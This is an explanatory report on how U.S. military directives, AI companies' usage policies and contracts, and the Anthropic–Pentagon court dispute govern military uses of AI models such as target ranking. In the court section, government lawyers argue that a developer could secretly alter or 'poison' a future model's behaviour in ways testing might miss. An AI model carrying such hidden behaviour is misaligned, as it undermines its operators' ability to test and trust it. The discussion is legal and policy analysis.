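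Some American analysts want the directive to go further. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the Pentagon still thinks of an autonomous weapon as a drone or a munition, while the decision to strike is moving into the software that combines sensor reports and assigns targets. They would extend the term to any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also favours an update over starting over. Congress may act as well. A Senate panel approved its own rules in 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

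Bondar and Mande's definition would still leave out M's third sale, because M only ranks the targets and an officer chooses among them. They also write that the directive would then cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill". That phrase might include M, but it might also include the program that orders the shells.

### M on the way to the front

Suppose the American army buys an AI model, M, and uses the same weights in three set-ups. How the army connects M in each one matters more than anything its maker did.

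| Set-up | Likely status under the directive | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| M prints a ranked list on a laptop, with no link to a weapon | Not a weapon system | The directive doesn't apply |
| M sits inside a missile launcher's controls and ranks targets, and an officer selects one | Semi-autonomous weapon | Testing and legal review, but no senior review |
| The launcher fires at the top of M's list without asking | Autonomous weapon | Testing, legal review and senior approval, normally twice |

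The middle row comes almost directly from the directive, which counts alerting an operator to possible targets and "prioritizing selected targets" as semi-autonomous functions if the operator keeps control over selecting targets.

The distinction between the first two rows is weaker. Suppose a clerk reads the top entry off the laptop and types its coordinates into the launcher. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as weapons together with the related equipment they need to work on their own. The launcher works without M, so M is probably outside the definition. But the officer sees the same list in both set-ups, which differ only by a cable. The rule is fairly hard to evade by relabelling a system, but an army could avoid testing under the directive by assembling the system without the cable.

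Convoy planning is outside the directive, since a truck route is not a weapon. The ICRC's test probably leaves it out too. ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* lists logistics as a military use of AI separately from decision support and autonomous weapons. A review could still find a legal problem. Suppose the army tells M to choose the routes the enemy is least likely to attack, and M has past reports showing that the enemy rarely bombs the streets around hospitals. M might then send ammunition trucks down those streets. Additional Protocol I forbids armies to use civilians as shields, so an officer who knowingly adopted that plan could be using an illegal method of warfare. A lawyer who classified the tool by its purpose would treat it as logistics and not examine the routes.

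### When the model changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I covers a "new" weapon but doesn't say when an altered weapon becomes new. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons is more specific. Changes made after initial operational testing must go through appropriate tests, and military departments must arrange legal reviews of modifications as well as purchases. An autonomous weapon that has passed senior review needs another if changes in its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval.

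The mention of algorithms is important for foundation models because replacing M with a newer version can change its behaviour a good deal while its mission stays the same. For example, the old version might put a hospital in its top ten once in a thousand lists, and the new one once in fifty. A reviewer who checked only the intended use would miss this difference, and would have to run the test again to find it.

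The directive sets no numerical threshold for the size of a change, and its rule on repeating senior review doesn't apply to semi-autonomous weapons or to software that gives advice on a laptop. Maven's owners replaced its language model within months. If a system like Maven is not a weapon system, the directive would not have required any new tests for that change, although the Pentagon tests new models for its own reasons.

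The White House memorandum says no vendor should be able to materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval, which would at least let reviewers know when a model has changed. It also asks for standard testing methods. But it orders agencies to rapidly bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers, and every replacement is another model to test.

The Pentagon may not have enough staff to check M again each time its maker releases a new version. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Weapons lawyers work elsewhere, so the shortage doesn't prove that legal reviews are late, but it does make repeat checks seem less likely.

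## How did AI companies rewrite their rules on military use?

Treaties and military directives bind governments. Companies that sell AI models set their own limits, mostly in usage policies that customers must accept, and can cut off customers who break them. Developers also publish model cards, which describe a model and list uses it wasn't made for, but *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that those lists are not legally binding.

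A usage policy can exclude a kind of customer, such as armies. It can ban an activity, such as developing weapons, for every customer. It can ban a harm, such as injuring people, whatever activity causes it. Or it can permit any legal use. Between January 2024 and May 2026, most of the big American companies moved their terms for military customers towards permitting any legal use. Their public policies, which cover everyone else, kept more of the old bans.

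### OpenAI drops "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI banned activities with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) compared this with the new policy, which barred customers from harming themselves or others. The new policy still gave "develop or use weapons" as an example but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI's log of policy changes describes the 10 January revision only as clearer wording and more guidance for particular services.

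OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix gave two reasons for the change: a broad principle such as "Don't harm others" was easier to remember and apply, and the company wanted to do some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The old wording had a weakness when applied to such tools, because a ban on "military" uses would allow software that protects a hospital's network from hackers but forbid the same software on an army base.

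Heidy Khlaaf, who had co-written a paper with OpenAI researchers that flagged the risk of military use, told The Intercept that the new policy put flexibility and legal compliance ahead of safety, because developing weapons and fighting wars are often lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University, thought the narrower word "weapons" left OpenAI free to support the systems around a weapon, including command and control. She considered it disingenuous to treat those systems as separate from the weapon.

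It isn't clear how much effect the old ban had in practice. In 2023, OpenAI declined to tell reporters whether it would enforce the ban.

### Google and "principal purpose"

Google's rules came closest to a design-intent test. It adopted them in 2018 after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage. The Maven targeting system later took its name from that programme. Google promised not to design or deploy weapons, or any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help to injure them (quoted in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026). It also ruled out surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both promises in February 2025. Its new principles commit it to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international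 law and human rights.

A missile-guidance program would have failed the principal-purpose test in Google's 2018 pledge, but M would have passed because its principal purpose is working with text. The pledge's word "implementation" also covered a targeting system built around M, since that system directly facilitates injury. But the pledge limited only what Google itself designed or deployed, and an army or a contractor usually builds the targeting system. Dropping the pledge therefore made the most difference to Google's own engineers, who could now help build such systems.

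### Anthropic's exceptions

In June 2024 Anthropic added exceptions to its usage policy that let government agencies it selected use Claude for legally authorised foreign-intelligence analysis. The bans on weapons design, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations stayed in place. Whether an exception applied depended first on the customer, then on the activity, and then on the law.

Anthropic later loosened its terms further for Claude Gov, until the two main limits left were the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

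### Microsoft, xAI and Mistral

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service under Microsoft's terms, so customers can get the same model under either company's rules. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, in a copy from November 2024, barred uses that break the law or violate other people's rights. The code that Microsoft applied to its AI services in July 2025 also barred using them "in any manner that can inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society". Taken literally, that rules out target ranking, and perhaps hospital summaries too, since a wrong summary can hurt a patient. To apply a rule this broad, somebody at Microsoft has to decide which harms count.

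xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, in its January 2025 version, prohibited critically harming human life, destroying property, and developing biological, chemical or mass-destruction weapons. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, and SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* keeps the same rules. Neither version's harm rule names rifles or ordinary bombs. But an air strike on a fuel depot is meant to destroy property, so an army that planned one with xAI's model Grok would break the public policy unless its contract set different terms.

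The French company Mistral still has a ban like the one OpenAI deleted. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) forbids content related to "weapons development, military and warfare". However, the policy doesn't apply to Mistral's open-source models or to models that run on a customer's or partner's computers, so the ban wouldn't cover an army that used its own servers.

Mistral earns 10 to 15 percent of its revenue from defence and has contracts with the French, Singaporean and Luxembourg armed forces, according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the agency, "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business." He accepted responsibility for choosing whom Mistral works with, so the company checks only who its customers are.

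### Hegseth's memorandum

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War. He wrote in the memorandum (Department of War, 2026) that the department must use "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He ordered the under secretary for acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July.

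The memorandum sets out the priorities behind that order. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a main criterion for buying them. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The case for a lawful-use term is reasonable, because voters can remove a government but not a software company, and a commander can't easily plan around a supplier that may rewrite its policy next month. Mensch makes a similar argument when he asks who Mistral is to tell soldiers what they are allowed to do.

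But a lawful-use standard restrains an army only as much as the law does. In a July 2026 letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons, and that it regularly buys huge commercial data sets containing Americans' personal data (Warren, 2026). New laws could close these gaps, but Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) described Congress in April as far from passing any.

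### What the companies signed

The companies were working with the Pentagon before the memorandum. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). The Intercept sued for the contract documents and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted.

The papers show that all four companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The Pentagon could give them test data and briefings on missions and threats, partly to inform how they developed their technology. In return, the companies would brief officials on how well their models performed and what risks to expect. Khlaaf objected to the risk forecasts because companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products.

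These papers also matter under export law, where contracts signed during development are part of the evidence of what a maker foresaw. A company that has agreed to refine its models for intelligence analysis and autonomous systems would struggle to claim that it had no military use in mind. It could still rely on the release for products developed for both listed and unlisted uses.

xAI was the first to accept the new standard for classified systems, as Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported on 23 February. Until then Claude had been the only model available there. The same article described OpenAI as "not close" to a deal, but four days later OpenAI signed one. Anthropic refused the lawful-use term, and its dispute with the Pentagon went to court.

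Google followed in April. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reports that the deal allows use for "any lawful government purpose". Some staff objected but, according to Fortune (2026), the company told them in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*, citing The Information, reports that Google and the Pentagon name two uses in their contract that the AI system is "not intended for" and for which it "should not be used". One is mass surveillance inside the United States. The other is autonomous weaponry, target selection included, without appropriate human oversight. In the EU, a provider's statement of what its product is for can determine which duties apply. The statement in Google's contract probably has little effect, because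 "should not" is weaker than "shall not" and the contract gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Warren noted that Reflection had not yet publicly released a model. She also asked whether all eight had signed the same terms, because the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing about them beyond "lawful operational use".

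| Company | Earlier rule | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No "military and warfare" (until January 2024) | "All lawful purposes", with conditions, for the Pentagon (February 2026) |
| Google | No technology whose principal purpose is injury (2018 to February 2025) | "Any lawful government purpose" for the Pentagon (April 2026) |
| xAI | No critical harm to human life (January 2025) | "All lawful use" for the Pentagon (February 2026) |
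| Microsoft | No use that can inflict harm (July 2025) | "Lawful operational use" for the Pentagon (May 2026) |
| Anthropic | One policy for all customers (until June 2024) | Exceptions for chosen agencies, with two bans kept |
| Mistral | No "military and warfare" on its own platform (November 2025) | Leaves use to defence customers (May 2026) |

In each of the first four rows, a company that had judged military uses by their activity, purpose or harm accepted legality as the standard for one very large customer. The Mistral row doesn't really show a change, since its two positions applied at the same time to different ways of delivering the model.

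### OpenAI's contract, clause by clause

OpenAI published part of its contract with the military. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted the day after the signing, begins with three red lines against mass surveillance inside the United States, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

The contract text is looser. Its first sentence lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols, and the limits come after that.

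The limit on weapons bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each shot. If senior officials approved an autonomous weapon under the directive, the red line would bar the Pentagon from running OpenAI's system in it, but this limit would not clearly do so. The limit on high-stakes decisions likewise applies only where existing rules already require a human decision.

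The original wording on surveillance barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which did not rule out monitoring with constraints. After several days of criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added stronger language on 2 March. The system must not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and the ban covers deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies.

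That addition seems to go beyond existing law, given Warren's point about the data the Pentagon buys. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave a gap, because an analyst who searches foreign messages and collects Americans' messages along the way hasn't set out to watch Americans. Warren asked whether the eight contracts allow this kind of incidental surveillance. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. This rule depends on who the customer is, which makes it easier to apply than any of the clauses about use.

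Critics focused on the first version. *Perfectly Transparent*, by the blogger drew337494, described OpenAI as committed to "not-quite prohibiting" the uses it had ruled out. The Intercept concluded that the deal allows whatever the government considers legal. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, called "all lawful use" highly unusual language for such a contract.

The criticism is largely right about the weapons clause. But restating a law in a contract has some effect, because OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it, whereas an outside company normally has no way to enforce a Pentagon directive.

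OpenAI also argues that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change wouldn't loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports this, because it gives the date of Directive 3000.09 but its clause on autonomous weapons refers to whatever "Department policy requires", with no date. The White House ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, so the two sides may soon have to settle which version applies.

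### Can cloud deployment do the limiting?

OpenAI's main answer to its critics is that the contract text is only one of its safeguards. The Pentagon uses the models through the cloud and never receives a copy to install on a drone or another device in the field. OpenAI runs its own safety software, including classifiers (programs that flag or block forbidden requests), which it can update. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also work on the deployment.

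Cloud-only deployment protects against autonomous weapons better than the contract clause does. A drone that has to keep fighting when the enemy jams its radio needs its software on board, so it can't rely on a cloud-only model. The protection is weaker while the radio link works, because the drone could take instructions from a model on a distant server.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* describes a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, in which OpenAI's models will turn spoken commands into digital instructions. OpenAI considers this consistent with its usage policy. Axios reported that OpenAI's bid excluded drone control, weapon integration and target selection.

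Classifiers should help most with detecting mass surveillance, because software that processes all the requests could identify a pattern that no single prompt reveals. Anthropic did not have that kind of access to the Pentagon's use of Claude Gov.

Neither layer does much to restrict M's third sale. A model running in a data centre can rank targets for an officer, and a classifier can't determine from the prompt whether an officer or a weapon will act on the list.

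Outsiders also can't check how the safeguards work. The Intercept found that the February contract has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but the Pentagon has not yet released the companies' agreements for classified networks, which may have one.

The contract lets OpenAI place its engineers in combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. The engineers might notice misuse, but their job is to help the military use the system.

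### OpenAI's rules since the contract

In July 2026 OpenAI published principles for its national security work. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) presents the contract's restrictions as consistent with these principles and supports new laws on the riskiest military uses. The principles are more permissive than "no use to direct autonomous weapons" suggests. OpenAI writes that targeting-related uses are "not categorically disallowed" but need closer scrutiny. Under the principles, appropriate human judgment doesn't require a person to decide on each action, as long as people make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other limits on use.

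OpenAI's principles also reject a line between offence and defence, because the same operation can count as either, depending on its purpose, context and intended effects. This is a general problem with sorting military uses by purpose, and OpenAI, which has to sort real requests, evidently found it serious. It plans to decide case by case and build up precedents, as a court does, but it promises to share them only within the company.

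The public policy is much stricter. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bans developing, buying or using weapons, including conventional ones. It also requires OpenAI's approval for any national security, intelligence or law enforcement purpose. The ban on weapons and the test of purpose therefore still apply to the general public, though OpenAI can grant a particular partner an exception for a particular use.

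### M under early and late rules

Suppose OpenAI had made M and sold it under each of its rules in turn.

| Rule | Hospital notes | Supply convoys | Target ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy until 10 January 2024 | Allowed | Banned as military | Banned as military |
| Public policy after 10 January 2024 | Allowed | Probably allowed | Probably banned |
| Pentagon contract, February 2026 | Allowed in a military hospital | Allowed | Allowed if lawful |
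| Public policy, November 2026 | Allowed, with a doctor reviewing | Needs approval | Banned without an exception |

The earliest rule is the easiest to apply, because a reviewer only has to know that the buyer is an army, but it is also the bluntest. Its ban on "military" uses might stop an army hospital from using M to summarise patients' notes, even though the work would be the same as in the civilian hospital. The January 2024 rule allows this use. It also allows the convoys, unless a reviewer thinks that delivering shells amounts to using weapons.

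Target ranking is harder to judge under the January 2024 rule. One careful reviewer could decide that M harms people by helping to choose where bombs fall. Another could decide that M only sorts reports, while an officer picks the target and a pilot uses the weapon. Suchman warned about the second reading when the policy changed. Because the rule does not clearly allow or forbid an ordinary military use, it fails the first test of coherence.

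Under the Pentagon contract, the army may rank targets if the ranking is lawful. But the Pentagon's own lawyers first decide whether it is lawful, and if OpenAI disagrees, it can do little except end the contract.

The consumer version of ChatGPT still refuses such requests. When The Intercept asked it in 2026 to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, it replied that it couldn't provide a prioritisation scheme.

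## What did the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon settle about a developer's limits?

Anthropic refused the lawful-use term that the Pentagon's other big AI suppliers accepted, and the dispute went to court. Two federal courts ruled on it within a month of each other in 2026 and reached opposite results. The judges had to decide much more about why Anthropic set its limits and how the government reacted than about what Anthropic had designed Claude to do.

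### From clearance to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The terms for military use always contained two limits, on "mass surveillance of Americans" and on "lethal autonomous warfare". For two years, no official recorded a security concern about either limit.

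In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Chief executive Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, traded emails and draft wording from 4 December to 4 March.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise military systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the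 California case, later noted that these threats contradict each other, because the Act would have treated the company as essential to national security.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

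Afterwards, Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. That week the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

The formal designation was much narrower than Hegseth's post. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary of the California case, reports that the Justice Department said on the record that military contractors could still use Claude for other customers. They could even use it as a tool to write software for a national security system. But more than a hundred customers who had read the post contacted Anthropic with worries. The company estimated that the measures could reduce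 its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

### What the two limits left out

Anthropic's limits were narrower than the size of the dispute suggests. The surveillance limit protected Americans, and the terms expressly allowed analyzing foreign intelligence, so the Pentagon could use Claude to study an Iranian officer's messages. The weapons limit concerned autonomous warfare, and a system that proposes targets to a person is not autonomous in the usual sense. Anthropic's terms would therefore probably have allowed the third sale of M, in which M ranks targets and an officer chooses among them.

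The Iran campaign was a practical test of the terms. Claude's exact role in Maven is unconfirmed, but each reported version fits them if people chose what to strike. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports the military's assurance that humans make the final decisions. Anthropic couldn't check that, since it doesn't see the Pentagon's prompts. The phrase "lethal autonomous warfare" also doesn't specify how much thought a person must give each target, which matters in a campaign this fast.

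A strike also hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Whether Claude played any part in it is unconfirmed, and Judge Lin did not discuss it. In the worst case for Anthropic, Maven would have put the school on a target list with Claude's help, because of an old record, and an officer would have approved the strike. Neither of Anthropic's limits would have applied even then, because the strike involved no surveillance of Americans and a person made the decision. The officer would still have had a duty under the law of war to verify the target. A developer that wanted to prevent such a mistake would need a term about accuracy or about how long a person must spend on each target, and Anthropic was seeking neither.

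Anthropic doesn't seem to have wanted a say over individual strikes. Amodei wrote on 26 February that the company had never objected to a particular military operation. The Pentagon's only evidence against this was that an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's use in an operation, which Michael took as a challenge. The record doesn't show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the operation's legality or something else. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in that operation.

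### The case for the limits

Anthropic based its case on what it knew as Claude's manufacturer. Amodei told the Pentagon that, based on its training and testing, the company did not believe Claude was safe for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance. He wrote that the proposed limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and weren't an attempt to second-guess the military. He also warned that Claude, if used for surveillance, might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

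Ordinary product makers put this kind of statement in their manuals. An aircraft maker that has tested a wing to a certain load tells the air force not to exceed it, and nobody accuses the maker of trying to command the air force. Anthropic also never asked the Pentagon to keep using Claude. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the work to another supplier, and Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court that the government can just not buy the model if it doesn't meet the government's needs.

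The comparison with the wing is weaker for surveillance, because a wing's limit doesn't depend on anyone's conscience. Amodei said publicly that in a few cases AI could undermine democratic values, and that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree to drop its limits. Anthropic also told the court that doing so would erode its founding purpose. It nevertheless defended both limits as a single package.

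### The case against a supplier's veto

The Pentagon's central claim was that elected officials and the law decide how an army fights. Michael wrote that Anthropic's terms restricted the military beyond what the law requires and so gave the company "an operational veto". His best example was a meeting on 4 December at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander under attack would have good reason to be alarmed by it.

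Thayer (2026) wrote *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he was concerned about the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier of something vital keeps control over lawful uses of it.

Government lawyers also argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model's behaviour in advance to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". Nobody can tell from a model's weights how it will behave in every situation, so a buyer has to rely partly on its developer, and testing might miss a change that appeared only in rare conditions. This concern is reasonable in principle, and the war-game studies show how much a model's behaviour can depend on its setting. But it applies to every developer, and the government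 conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model.

The Pentagon also argued that declining to buy Claude would not necessarily keep it out of military systems, because contractors can build it into the products they sell to the Pentagon. If the Pentagon cancelled its own contract with Anthropic, those copies would remain in use under Anthropic's terms. Judge Lin replied that this concern did not appear in Michael's memorandum and that ordinary procurement rules seem able to deal with subcontractors.

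The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was over who gets to set limits on the use of Claude. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either barred purpose. If that is right, the limits barely restrict the military in practice.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Hegseth had made the designations under two different laws, so Anthropic challenged one in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which has exclusive jurisdiction over cases under the second law. Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August.

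Lin's case concerned 10 U.S.C. 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system, plant harmful functions in it or "otherwise subvert" it. The Pentagon's own 2012 instructions attributed the danger to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Lin read the law as aimed at hidden attacks. A company that openly insists on a contract term is doing nearly the opposite, and she wrote that a vendor doesn't become a potential adversary by being stubborn in negotiations.

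The facts didn't support the government's case either. Michael had warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour mid-battle. Anthropic showed that it can't access a model after delivery, and the government stopped pressing the point. Its lawyers then argued that a future version might arrive already "poisoned". Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it.

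She also found that officials had skipped steps the law requires. Hegseth had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work, but the record contained only a stock phrase. A Pentagon regulation calls for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, wrote it.

Lin's broadest finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance", and the memorandum cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin didn't believe this, because the restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. She also held that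 Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond.

Lin's order protects Anthropic from being punished as a saboteur, but it does not give the company a right to sell Claude to the military on its own terms. She wrote that the Pentagon may choose whatever AI vendor it likes, and the order leaves it free to end its contracts lawfully.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The other designation rested on 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation during the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

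The D.C. Circuit decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* on 25 September 2026. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, upheld the designation, and Judge Henderson dissented. Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic, including one from employees of OpenAI and Google and another from former service secretaries and retired officers. Thayer filed the only outside brief for the government.

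Much depended on the meaning of a few verbs in a 2018 law, which defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation. Anthropic argued that this list describes hostile acts. The D.C. Circuit majority disagreed, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. CCIA, a technology trade association, filed a brief for Anthropic, so its criticism of the ruling is not neutral, but it quotes the opinion closely. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". On that reading, a supplier can pose a supply-chain risk without a bad motive, because what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic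 does it".

This reading has some support. "Maliciously" is attached to only one item in the list, which suggests that Congress knew how to require malice and didn't do so elsewhere. A soldier whose software stops working is in the same trouble whatever the supplier's motive. But "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage, and lawyers normally read a general word at the end of a list in light of the words before it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words about the law point to different threats.

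The majority's definition also doesn't fully fit the facts of this case. Anthropic couldn't make Claude refuse anything after delivery, so its contract terms couldn't stop the software from working in a battle. It could sue, stop supplying Claude or decline to provide the next version. Those powers matter to a customer that replaces its models every few months, but most software vendors have them too.

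The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports the appeals court's view that the government acted because Anthropic refused to accept contract terms, not because of its speech. Lin had considered that explanation and rejected it. She had also reviewed more than the appeals court did, including Trump's order and Hegseth's post, which contained insults and banned all business between Anthropic and military contractors.

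| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Key verb | "Subvert", by an adversary | "Manipulate" |
| Does motive matter? | Yes, the law targets covert hostile acts | No |
| Cause of the designation | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of terms |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

Because the laws differ, both results can stand for now. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law. But the ruling in Washington didn't revive Trump's instruction to every agency or Hegseth's ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth's ban had no basis in any statute.

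### The dissent and the petition for rehearing

Judge Henderson reached the opposite conclusion from the same definition. She read the 2018 law as a response to "nefarious actors" and to "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had stated its terms openly, so in her view it was not a supply-chain risk.

Her most practical objection was that the majority's definition could also cover other contractors. Under that definition, she wrote, a contractor that is willing to enforce its restrictions poses "not only a risk but a certainty of manipulating" the product if the Pentagon finds those restrictions unreasonable. Software licences contain many restrictions. A mapping company, for example, might limit how many soldiers may use its program or forbid them to copy it. The majority's reading leaves the Pentagon to decide which of these terms threaten national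 security, and the courts review that decision with considerable deference.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The petition was still pending in the second half of November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. That is a small sample, and courts rehear very few cases. The government's appeal against Lin's provisional order has been on hold in the Ninth Circuit since both sides agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

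### A supplier's motive and a product's purpose

Both courts spent a lot of effort on intent, but it was Anthropic's intent towards the government, which is different from design intent.

Suppose a truck maker forbids an army to load its trucks with more than three tonnes. The maker might be a pacifist who wants to slow the delivery of shells, or an engineer who is worried about the axles. A judge could establish the maker's motive without learning how much the axles can carry. To find that out, somebody has to check the design records or test a loaded truck.

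No judge did the equivalent for Claude. Lin recorded Anthropic's belief that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and the government didn't dispute that the company held it. She didn't need to decide whether the belief was correct. The majority in Washington treated balancing the risks of new technology as the Secretary's job, which in effect leaves the army to judge whether a model is fit for a weapon. The law of war and the Pentagon's directive on autonomy also leave that review to the state. But the developer knows things about a model's failures that the army may not, and neither ruling requires the army to consider what the developer tells it.

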